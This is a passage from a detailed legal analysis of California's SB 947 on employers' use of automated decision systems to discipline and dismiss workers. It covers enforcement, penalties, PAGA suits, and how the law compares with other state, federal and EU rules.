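To show compliance, an employer must have followed section 1524, on notices, as well as section 1522. On a literal reading, a warehouse that found good evidence for a score but sent no notice can't clear itself of the charge of failing to corroborate. A court would probably try to avoid that harsh result and penalise only the missing notice.

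The party bringing the claim still bears the burden of proof for the three general bans, the employee's right to a description of her data, and retaliation. For example, an agency that accuses a hotel of using software to infer which housekeepers are pregnant has to prove it.

### The stray word "deactivation"

The burden shifts once someone shows that an employer used an ADS to make a "disciplinary or deactivation decision". The phrase omits termination, and "deactivation" appears nowhere else in the act. Legislators added the clause in the same amendments that removed deactivation from the employer's duties.

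An employer could argue that the burden therefore never shifts when it dismisses someone. The literal wording supports that argument, but little else does. The same sentence requires the employer to justify "the disciplinary or termination decision", which would make little sense if terminations were excluded. The clause also enforces section 1522(b) and (c), which both cover termination. The Senate's final floor analysis described the trigger as a "disciplinary or termination decision", although the Assembly's analysis repeated the error.

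The mistake shouldn't matter for the picker, because dismissing someone for missing a target is a disciplinary decision. It could matter in a layoff. If a call centre cuts 60 jobs for financial reasons and uses scores to choose which workers to dismiss, it can argue that it disciplined nobody. A court that read the clause literally would then make the agency prove primary reliance for all 60. A court would more likely treat "deactivation" as a mistake for "termination", but an employer facing 60 violations has good reason to make that argument.

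### Retaliation

Section 1526 forbids retaliation against an employee who uses her rights under the act or alleges a violation, even if the allegation is wrong. If an employee complains that software chose her for a warning, and the investigation finds that her supervisor had never seen the software's score, the employer still may not punish her for complaining.

The agency has to prove why the employer acted, which is often the hardest part of a retaliation case. Suppose the call centre moves the agent to night shifts three weeks after her complaint and says it was short of staff. The timing suggests retaliation, but the company may have moved five other agents too, which would support its explanation.

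SB 947 sets the same $500 penalty for retaliation as for a late notice. An employee may have a better remedy outside the act. California employers generally can't fire someone for complaining about unlawful treatment, and an employee fired for that reason can sue the employer herself.

### What 40 unlawful dismissals would cost

Suppose a warehouse dismisses 40 pickers over a year, each time relying primarily on a monitoring tool, without corroborating the decisions or sending notices. The penalty would depend on how the agency or court counts violations.

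| Way of counting | Sum | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The whole practice is one violation | 1 × $500 | $500 |
| Each uncorroborated dismissal is a violation | 40 × $500 | $20,000 |
| Each missing notice is a further violation | 80 × $500 | $40,000 |

The $500 reading is weak, because on 4 June legislators changed the penalty to $500 "per violation", and section 1522 regulates each decision. The other two readings are both reasonable. Corroboration and notice are separate duties in separate sections, which favours $40,000. An employer could reply that once it had skipped corroboration, it could not truthfully send the notice. That is a poor excuse, but a court might hesitate to impose two penalties for what began as one failure.

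The cost of checking the scores is harder to estimate because no legislative analysis of SB 947 gives a figure for a private employer. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 7 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of the vetoed bill, estimated that one additional state employee would cost about $150,000 a year in salary and benefits. That is roughly $72 per working hour. If each review took two hours, 40 reviews would cost about $5,800, well under the $20,000 penalty. But hiring a full-time reviewer would cost as much as the penalties for 300 violations.

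The California Chamber of Commerce warned that "minor or inadvertent administrative errors" could expose employers to substantial penalties. Its concern about proportion is reasonable, because sending notice of a Friday dismissal the following Monday carries the same penalty as dismissing a worker without anyone checking the decision. For a large company, though, the amounts are small. The Labor Commissioner's $5.9 million citation against Amazon over warehouse quotas equals the penalties for 11,800 violations of SB 947, at $500 each.

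In a court action, the Commissioner or prosecutor can seek attorney's fees and a temporary or preliminary injunction, which applies while the case continues, in addition to penalties. An order to stop using the tool for dismissals could disrupt a warehouse more than a $20,000 penalty would. Prosecutors can also seek injunctions against continued violations under section 181 while that section remains in effect.

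The same clause confusingly allows "injunctive relief, including punitive damages", although an injunction is a court order and punitive damages are money awarded to punish especially bad conduct. It also refers to an "action for damages", but section 1526.1 provides no ordinary damages to which punitive damages could be added. The Judiciary Committee suggested that McNerney reconsider the provision, since agencies could already recover penalties and fees, but legislators left it in. An employer would have a good argument that a court can't award punitive damages without actual damages, and an agency would answer that this reading makes the reference to punitive damages meaningless.

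### How many cases the Labor Commissioner can handle

The Labor Commissioner's office expected up to 4,000 complaints a year under SB 947, according to the Assembly Appropriations Committee's analysis of 5 August. The committee estimated that enforcement would cost between $600,000 and the low millions of dollars a year. The office estimated that 285 additional investigations would cost about $5.1 million a year, or nearly $18,000 each. In its May analysis, the Senate Appropriations Committee had also expected annual costs "in the millions of dollars", based on similar legislation.

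These estimates are probably too high for the final law. They include the cost of covering independent contractors, whom legislators later removed from the bill, and the floor analyses at the end of August repeated the figures without adjusting them. Many contractors who lost access to an app would have had good reason to complain. But the estimate for SB 7, which also covered contractors, was much lower. For that bill, the Commissioner's office expected to need about $603,000 in the first year and $570,000 a year afterwards, and more if it received "more than a few dozen" complaints. The committee thought a few dozen was too low for a state with nearly 17 million wage and salary workers.

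The office mainly enforces wage and hour laws, and told the committee it would need extra staff with technical expertise. An investigator who can read a timesheet may not know how to determine how a scoring tool used data from a broken scanner. SB 947 appropriates no money for this work, so the office will have to get the staff through the state budget or reassign them from other cases.

If the office received 4,000 complaints and investigated 285, about 7% of complaints would lead to an investigation. An employer that dismissed one person without a review would then face an average penalty of about $36 if that person complained, even if every investigation ended in a $500 citation. The two-hour review would have cost $144, so counting only penalties, the employer would save money by breaking the law.

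If ten of the pickers at the warehouse with 40 dismissals complained, and each complaint had an independent 7% chance of being investigated, there would be about a 52% chance that the office investigated at least one. If that investigation uncovered all 40 cases, the expected penalty would be a little over $10,000, compared with $5,800 for the reviews. This is a rough illustration, since officials don't choose cases at random, but it suggests that the penalty is a stronger deterrent for a large employer with a bad system than for a small one that skips a single review. It also assumes that pickers complain, which those who never learn about the tool are unlikely to do.

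### Whether employees can sue under PAGA

Legislators removed the express private right of action from SB 947 in June, but employees might still be able to sue under the California Labor Code's Private Attorneys General Act (PAGA). PAGA lets employees sue to recover civil penalties on the state's behalf, according to the California Labor and Workforce Development Agency's *Private Attorneys General Act (PAGA)*. SB 947 doesn't mention PAGA, and no court has decided whether employees can use it to collect the $500 penalties.

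PAGA's wording favours employees. Section 2699(a) of *The Labor Code Private Attorneys General Act of 2004* (California Legislature, 2025) applies to any Labor Code provision with a civil penalty that the Labor and Workforce Development Agency or one of its divisions can assess and collect. SB 947 is part of the Labor Code, and the Labor Commissioner, who heads one of those divisions, can include its penalty in citations. PAGA also applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so SB 947 didn't have to refer to it.

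Employers can argue in response that legislators deliberately removed workers' right to sue and can't have meant to let them sue through PAGA instead. The Judiciary Committee wrote in June that only the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors could now bring actions. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), a law firm's review published after the signing, reports that all but one of the session's AI and privacy bills leave enforcement to state agencies or the attorney general. Neither discusses PAGA. The deleted provision would have let workers recover damages for themselves, whereas a PAGA plaintiff collects the state's penalties, so deleting it doesn't necessarily rule out PAGA claims. The employees' reading seems stronger for uncorroborated dismissals, but the question remains unsettled.

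PAGA is much weaker for missing notices. Its 2024 reform, *Assembly Bill No. 2288* (2024), bars suits over any "posting, notice, agency reporting, or filing requirement", apart from certain payroll and injury reports. Seyfarth Shaw's *Litigating California Wage & Hour Class and PAGA Actions*, a law firm's guide, reads this as exempting provisions that merely require notice, a description that fits section 1524 well. In the warehouse example, a PAGA suit could therefore recover at most $20,000, not $40,000.

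Before suing, the picker would have to file a notice online with the state agency and send it to her employer by certified mail. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 2699.3* applies this requirement even to Labor Code provisions outside PAGA's main list, and SB 947 did not amend that list. A rulemaking document from the California Labor and Workforce Development Agency (2026) explains that the notice must identify the sections violated and describe "the facts and theories" behind the claim, which is difficult for someone who only suspects that software chose her. If the Labor Commissioner cites the employer in time for the same violation on the same facts, the picker can't sue.

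She could seek penalties for the other 39 dismissals as well as her own, but only for the kinds of violation she personally suffered. She might also lose the burden shift, because it applies to actions "brought pursuant to this part", meaning SB 947, and PAGA is a different part of the Labor Code. She would then have to prove primary reliance herself. The protection against arbitration agreements doesn't apply to her, because it covers only cases that the Commissioner or a prosecutor starts.

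The 2024 reform also lowers penalties for careful employers. If the warehouse had taken all reasonable steps to comply before it received her notice, the court could normally award no more than 15% of the penalty sought, or $3,000 of the $20,000. If it took those steps within 60 days after the notice, the cap would be 30%, or $6,000. Reasonable steps can include training supervisors and correcting their conduct. An employer that also cures the violation may owe no penalty, but to cure it under PAGA, the employer must make each affected employee whole. PAGA defines this for unpaid wages but not for a job lost because of a faulty score.

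If the court awarded the full $20,000, the state would receive 65% and the 40 pickers would split the other 35%, or $175 each. Few people would sue for that amount, but the employer would also have to pay a winning employee's reasonable attorney's fees, so a lawyer might still take the case.

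## Other state, federal and European rules on automated dismissal

SB 947 doesn't entitle the dismissed picker to money or her old job, but another law might. Depending on what went wrong with her score, her employer may also have broken California's rules on discrimination by automated systems or the state privacy agency's rules on automated decisions.

### California's rules on automated discrimination

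The California Civil Rights Council writes regulations under the state's main employment discrimination law. Its rules on automated systems took effect on 1 October 2025, according to the Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). They prohibit employers from using a system that discriminates against employees on a protected basis, such as race or disability, unless the employer has a valid defence. The rules cover dismissal because they list freedom from discharge as a benefit of employment.

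The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) defines an automated-decision system (ADS) more broadly than SB 947 does. Its definition covers any computational process that makes a decision or "facilitates human decision making", including algorithms, meaning any set of rules a computer follows to make calculations. A payroll program that flags people for dismissal after a third late arrival may or may not be an ADS under SB 947, but it would almost certainly be one under these regulations. The regulations cover fewer private employers than SB 947, though, because a business generally needs at least five employees, including part-time staff and those outside California.

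Any worker's scanner can break, so the picker has no discrimination claim on that ground alone. She might have one if the tool marked workers down for every gap in scanning and she had taken extra breaks because of a medical condition. The council's rules also cover proxies, meaning characteristics closely correlated with a protected one. To prove that her employer dismissed her because of her condition, she has to show that it was a substantial factor in the decision, though not necessarily the only one. If she wins, she may get her job back with back pay.

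The rules don't require employers to test their systems for bias, but a court may consider whether an employer did, how recent and thorough the tests were, and how the employer responded to the results. An employer that found a problem and kept using the tool could be in a worse position than if it had never tested it. SB 947 complicates such tests a little, because it forbids using software to guess an employee's race.

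Employers must also keep personnel records for four years, including the data fed into and produced by an automated system. The warehouse therefore has to keep the picker's scan records and her 71% score. SB 947 sets no retention period, so an investigator working under it may depend on records kept only because of the discrimination rules.

The council's rules give employees no right to opt out of or appeal an automated decision, according to *California Employers Face New Challenges for HR Data Processing*, a guide by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

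### The privacy agency's test of human involvement

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) provides for opt-outs and appeals in regulations it adopted in July 2025. They took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the CPPA's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions, a deadline the CPPA confirms in *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). A business that starts using a new tool after that date must comply before using it.

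These rules apply when technology replaces or "substantially replaces" human decisionmaking in a significant decision about a person. Demotion, suspension and termination all count as significant, and so do hiring and pay. A tool substantially replaces human judgment if the business uses its output without human involvement. Francis and Gluck (2025), in *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits*, set out what a reviewer must do for a decision to count as having human involvement:

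- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision

Francis and Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, call this a relatively high bar. It is higher than SB 947's, which requires only that "a human" corroborate the decision and lets that person rely solely on the system's own data. An employer could therefore satisfy SB 947 with a review that the privacy agency would not count as human involvement.

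| How the warehouse reviews the picker's score | SB 947 | Privacy rules |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody looks at it | Unlawful | Allowed, with advance notice and an opt-out or appeal |
| A manager clicks "approve" | Unlawful | Same as if nobody looked |
| A clerk who doesn't understand the tool adds up the scans again | Probably lawful, with a postuse notice | Probably the same as if nobody looked |
| A trained manager with authority studies the score and the shift log, and the score holds up | Lawful, with a postuse notice | No notice, opt-out or appeal required |

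In the third case, the warehouse must follow both sets of rules. It has to tell pickers in advance, in plain language, what it uses the tool for, what kinds of personal information affect the score, and how it uses the score to make decisions. It also has to let them either opt out of the tool or appeal to a person who understands the output and can overturn the decision. The exceptions that let employers withhold an opt-out for certain hiring, scheduling and pay decisions don't apply to dismissal. If a picker opts out after the tool has started scoring her, the warehouse must stop using it on her within 15 business days.

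For most dismissals, employers will probably choose the appeal, because a warehouse can hardly run two systems of supervision at once. An appeal would still help the picker more than SB 947's internal check, because she could tell someone about the broken scanner. She could also ask how the tool worked and what part it played in her dismissal. The employer's answer may include her score, but it can leave out trade secrets.

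The privacy rules also cover some people SB 947 leaves out. They apply to "independent contracting opportunities" as well as employment, so a courier may be entitled to an appeal if a large platform cuts them off by software alone. But the rules generally apply only to medium and large for-profit employers, according to *California's Long-Awaited Final Regulations*, a summary by the employment-law firm Littler. A school district's clerk therefore has to rely on SB 947.

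An early draft of the CPPA's rules went further, covering tools that "substantially facilitate" human decisions, which would have included many scores that managers only consult. The agency explained in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* that it had narrowed the definition to focus on riskier uses, simplify compliance and bring the rules closer to those elsewhere, and that it might revisit the definition later. It also dropped a duty to notify people of adverse decisions. SB 947's postuse notice restores a similar duty, but only for discipline and dismissal.

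The privacy rules require a covered business to assess the risks before it uses automated processing to infer employees' performance from systematic observation, even if a careful manager makes every decision. Continuous scan counts probably qualify. The assessment must weigh the risks to employees' privacy against the benefits. Businesses have until the end of 2027 to assess some existing uses, and must send the agency a summary by 1 April 2028. Employees don't automatically see the assessment, but the agency and the attorney general can demand the full report.

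In the first half of 2027, a large California employer may still dismiss people by software alone if it gives advance notice and offers an opt-out or an appeal. From July, SB 947 bars employers from dismissing employees this way. The privacy rules on dismissal will then matter mainly for contractors and for employees whose dismissals get too little human review.

### Overlapping notices and local ordinances

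In the enacted text on GovBuddy, section 1526.3 exempts an employer that complies with SB 947's notice requirements from "substantially similar" notice provisions on employment decisions in any other state law. Section 1526.4 makes an exception for the privacy agency's regulations, so an employer covered by both SB 947 and those regulations must comply with both. The warehouse therefore can't skip its advance notice by promising to send a postuse notice later.

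Because of that exception, section 1526.3 has very little effect at present. The Civil Rights Council's rules require no comparable notice, and the section preserves the rules on warehouse quotas. It could matter if legislators pass something like AB 1898, the failed bill on advance notice of workplace AI, because an employer might then argue that its postuse notice was enough. That argument would be weak, since a notice on the day of dismissal serves a different purpose from one given 90 days before a tool goes into use. Legislators could also rule it out in the new law.

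Section 1526.4 refers to "privacy-related" regulations that the agency has "duly adopted". Legislators very likely meant this to include the agency's rules on automated decisions, because the section cites the provision of the privacy act that lets the agency regulate them. An employer could still argue that rules about dismissal have nothing to do with privacy, and critics accused the agency of exceeding its authority while it was drafting the rules.

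Section 1526.2 lets cities and counties keep or pass ordinances that give covered employees "equal or greater protection". Los Angeles, for example, could require reviewers to look at evidence from outside the system or require employers to hear the employee's side first. The section protects ordinances only for employees covered by SB 947. A city that wanted to protect contracted couriers would need other legal authority, though SB 947 does not expressly forbid such an ordinance.

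### The companion laws

The other workplace laws that Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 mostly concern what happens before or around a dismissal. SB 951 amends the state law requiring employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, relocation or closure. That law applies to workplaces that have employed 75 or more people in the past year (Heller and Wilger, *California Expands State WARN Act Obligations*). Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) reports that employers must now disclose more when AI or other automated technology causes the job losses, while the size thresholds, notice period and penalties stay the same. SB 951 also adds one temporary section to the Labor Code, according to the enacted title in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026).

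If the call centre replaced 60 agents with a chatbot, SB 951 would require it to disclose the chatbot's role, but wouldn't require anyone to check the scores that determined which agents lost their jobs.

AB 1883 could prevent some scores from being created. It bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to recognise or predict an employee's emotional state, or to collect neural data, which HR Dive describes as information from measuring the central or peripheral nervous system. It makes an exception for safety. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg wrote before the signing, in *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance*, that employers may still use other monitoring, including video, time tracking and location tracking.

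AB 1883's proposed ban on inferring emotions may cover the empathy scores that call-centre workers complain about. A tool that classifies an agent as feeling impatient from her voice is inferring an emotion, but one that only counts how often she says "I'm sorry to hear that" arguably isn't, even if the vendor calls the result an empathy score. SB 947 would let an employer use either score once a human had corroborated it, so AB 1883 would protect the agent better if her employer uses a tool that infers emotion.

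Tobey and colleagues note that AB 1331 restricts surveillance tools in workplace bathrooms whether or not they use AI. Its effect on dismissals is limited because a warehouse can use the gap in a picker's scanner records to tell how long she was away, without a sensor in the bathroom.

### Illinois, Colorado and New York City

Illinois law comes closest to regulating the same decisions as SB 947. Since 1 January 2026, the state's Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating in decisions such as hiring, discipline and discharge, and has required them to tell employees when they use AI for such decisions. A picker in Illinois should therefore learn that AI plays a part in dismissals even if it is never the main reason, which is more than SB 947 requires. But the Act does not require anyone to check her score. It also covers only AI, so a simple program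 that counts scans may fall outside it.

Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024, covering "consequential decisions" in employment and several other fields. That version required employers using high-risk systems to notify people beforehand, give reasons for an adverse decision, and let them correct wrong data and appeal, with human review if technically feasible. The right to correct data would have helped the picker. In 2025, after objections from industry, legislators postponed the law to 30 June 2026 and discussed rewriting it. Descriptions of the 2024 act, like early summaries of SB 947, may therefore not reflect what employers must do now.

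Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have them audited for bias, publish a summary of the audit, and notify candidates. The law doesn't cover dismissal, but it is useful evidence of how SB 947 might work, because both leave the employer to judge how much a tool influenced a decision and rely heavily on complaints.

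New York City's law has had poor results. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit. It couldn't determine how many of the rest were breaking the law, because an employer that decides its tool isn't influential enough to be covered doesn't have to post anything. The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in 2025. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The city had received only two complaints in two years.

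California's Labor Commissioner expects far more complaints than that, and a dismissed employee has a stronger reason to complain than a rejected applicant who never met the employer. SB 947 also requires the employer to prove that it didn't rely primarily on an automated system, which the New York law doesn't. But New York's early experience suggests that many employers will privately decide that such a law doesn't apply to them, and that the agency may not notice.

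### The EU's Platform Work Directive

The European Union's main privacy law already restricts solely automated decisions, as the Uber cases showed. The Platform Work Directive adds stricter rules for people who get work through apps. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, so a driver's rights depend partly on how and when his country did so.

Under the directive, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any equally harmful decision. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can ask for a review and should get a reasoned reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that isn't possible, compensate the worker.

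| | SB 947 | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees in any industry | People working through platforms, including the self-employed |
| Human role | Corroborates a decision that relies primarily on a system | Takes the decision |
| Reviewers | Any human | Competent, trained people with authority to override the system |
| On dismissal or deactivation | Notice that a system was the primary basis | Written reasons |
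| Afterwards | Description of the employee's data, on request | Review on request, then correction or compensation |

The directive also protects the people who oversee the systems from dismissal for doing that job. It bans platforms from using personal data to predict whether someone will exercise fundamental rights, such as the right to join a union. SB 947 allows such predictions as long as the employer doesn't use them against a worker.

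The European rules are much stronger than SB 947 for couriers but weaker for warehouse pickers and call-centre agents, because the directive doesn't apply to ordinary employers. Those workers have only the general privacy law and their country's employment law on unfair dismissal, which gives considerable protection in much of Europe.

### Whether SB 947 is the first law of its kind

The law's supporters and much of the press call it the first of its kind. The California Federation of Labor Unions described the bills it sponsored as "first-in-the-nation", and Maxwell used the same phrase for a ban on "AI-only firing decisions".

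The claim is correct in that narrow form. Tobey and colleagues found no other state that bans relying solely on a system for these decisions, and neither Illinois law nor the 2024 Colorado act contains such a ban. Many states have privacy laws that let consumers opt out of automated profiling for important decisions, and some of these laws mention employment. But Squire Patton Boggs notes that California's is the only comprehensive state privacy law with duties covering human resources data, so the opt-outs generally don't help employees in other states.

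Other American rules covered automated dismissal before SB 947. Illinois law has covered discharge and discipline since January 2026, and the rules of California's own Civil Rights Council have done so since three months earlier. The privacy agency adopted the idea of treating a dismissal differently when no human was properly involved a year before Newsom signed SB 947. Merchant welcomed the new laws as some of the strongest protections for workers in the country but added that they were also some of the only ones, which seems fair.

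### The executive order and Congress

The Trump administration has tried to discourage states from regulating AI. On 11 December 2025, the president signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to list those it considered too burdensome. The order also put some states' federal broadband money at risk. In it, the president singled out Colorado's act for criticism.

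An executive order can't cancel a state law, but a court can if the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. The task force that the Justice Department set up in January 2026 still has to win on those grounds. The order didn't deter McNerney from introducing SB 947 in California less than two months later. By the end of September 2026, the White House was promoting self-regulation by AI companies, according to WilmerHale. The "morally binding" agreement that executives made there concerns AI safety rather than automated dismissal, and it doesn't displace any state's law.

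The task force would also have trouble finding a good argument against SB 947. The law regulates how employers treat employees in California, a subject states have always regulated, and a vendor can sell the same scoring tool unchanged in California and Texas. The common objection that state AI laws burden developers who sell one product across the country is therefore weaker against SB 947. Employers might have a better case that the required notice compels speech, but the notice is a short factual statement to one employee, and courts usually tolerate such requirements.

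Congress could override SB 947 by statute. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, but supporters of preemption have kept trying. A law that blocked only state rules on developing AI models would not affect SB 947, but one that blocked state rules on *using* AI could remove much of it. Some of SB 947 might survive, because it also covers systems based on statistics or data analytics. California might then still require a human check on a simple scan counter but not on a more sophisticated tool, which would perversely give employers a reason to buy AI to avoid the check.

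### Federal labor law and workers' legal rights

The National Labor Relations Act, an older federal statute, is a more immediate threat to one part of SB 947. It protects most private-sector employees who organise or act together over working conditions. In *San Diego Building Trades Council v. Garmon* (1959), the US Supreme Court held that states generally can't regulate conduct that the act even arguably protects or prohibits, so that those disputes are left to the National Labor Relations Board.

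Section 1522(a)(3) of SB 947 bans using a system to predict and punish the exercise of legal rights, expressly including rights under federal labor law. If the call centre's software predicted which agents would join a union and the company cut their hours, the company would already be violating federal law. If the Labor Commissioner also imposed a $500 penalty, the company could cite *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), in which the Supreme Court stopped Wisconsin from refusing to do business with repeat violators of federal labor law. The Court objected that the state was adding its own punishment to the federal one, and SB 947 would do much the same.

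California could reply that it is regulating a technology, not labor relations. That reply would have been stronger under an earlier draft, which an employer could violate just by making a prediction. Under the enacted text, every violation includes an adverse action against a worker, and federal law already covers adverse actions over union activity. The employer would probably win this argument. Section 1522(a)(1), which bans using a system to violate federal labor law, has the same weakness.

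The loss would be limited because California could still apply both bans to retaliation over wage claims, safety complaints or medical leave, which the federal act mostly leaves to other laws. It could also apply them to public employees and farm workers, whom the act doesn't cover. SB 947 is also severable, so if a court blocked one application, the rest would stand.

The main duties look much safer. In *Metropolitan Life v. Massachusetts* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to set minimum employment standards that apply to union and non-union workers alike. A rule that a human must check a score before an employer uses it to dismiss someone fits that description well and doesn't favour either side in bargaining.

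News coverage in the days after the signing mentioned no lawsuit against SB 947. Employers don't have to follow the law until July 2027, and a court might dismiss a suit brought now as premature because the company doesn't yet face a real prospect of a penalty. The California Chamber of Commerce still complains of "overly broad definitions or undefined standards", and an employer is most likely to make that argument when defending against one of the first citations.
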